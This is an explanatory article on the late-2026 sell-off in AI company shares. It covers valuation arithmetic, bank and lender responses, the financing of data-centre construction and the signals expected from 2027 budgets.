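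Such a forecast can halve a company's share price even while construction keeps growing. Suppose a chip maker pays out all its profits and investors want a 10% return. If they expect profits to grow 40% a year for four years and 5% a year after that, the shares are worth about 63 times last year's profit. If they come to expect growth of 40% for only one year, 8% a year for the next three and 5% a year after that, the shares are worth about 30 times last year's profit, or 52% less. Profits rise every year in both cases. Nobody knows exactly what Nvidia's shareholders expected in October, but the shares' 47.5% fall could have happened without anyone expecting construction to shrink.

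Barclays reached a similar view of the industry after the November rout. Its analysts expected the risks to make construction "slower and more selective" but not to derail it. Barclays' downgrade in October had helped start the selling, so the firm was not always optimistic.

Less is known about private funding. Oracle announced on 23 November that it had all the money it needed to fulfil its computing contract with OpenAI, and its shares rose 12.3%, almost twice as much as the Nasdaq. CoreWeave planned to borrow at least $4 billion more. Large, established borrowers could still raise money, or expected to, but these examples are little evidence about smaller companies. Venture totals for the last quarter of 2026 are not yet available, and many of the rounds they cover will reflect prices that investors agreed before November.

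### Too early to know

Two months after the fall in AI shares, construction activity is not yet evidence of what executives have decided since, because most of the data centres being built in December 2026 date from decisions made when credit was easier. British railway spending similarly kept rising for two years after share prices peaked in 1845, mostly on lines that promoters had planned during the boom.

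The hyperscalers should announce their 2027 budgets early that year, and these will be better evidence. If Amazon and Alphabet raise theirs as planned while neoclouds cut back, finance was probably the main constraint. If all of them cut, doubts about demand are a more likely reason. Meta's plan to list a new class of shares in January will also test whether lower share prices make it harder to pay for building. A company that needs a fixed sum must issue 25% more shares if their price has fallen by 20%.

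Nobody can yet tell whether OpenAI's flat revenue reflects weaker demand for AI or customers moving to its rivals. Weaker demand would hurt everyone who builds data centres, while a move to rivals would mostly hurt OpenAI and its suppliers. The Federal Reserve is uncertain too. Its chair, Kevin Warsh, said in November that its staff were modelling three futures for AI: a productivity boom, rising unemployment, and a disappointing payoff that drags down share prices (Xinhua's *U.S. stocks tank as AI sell-off deepens ahead of Nvidia earnings* (2026)).
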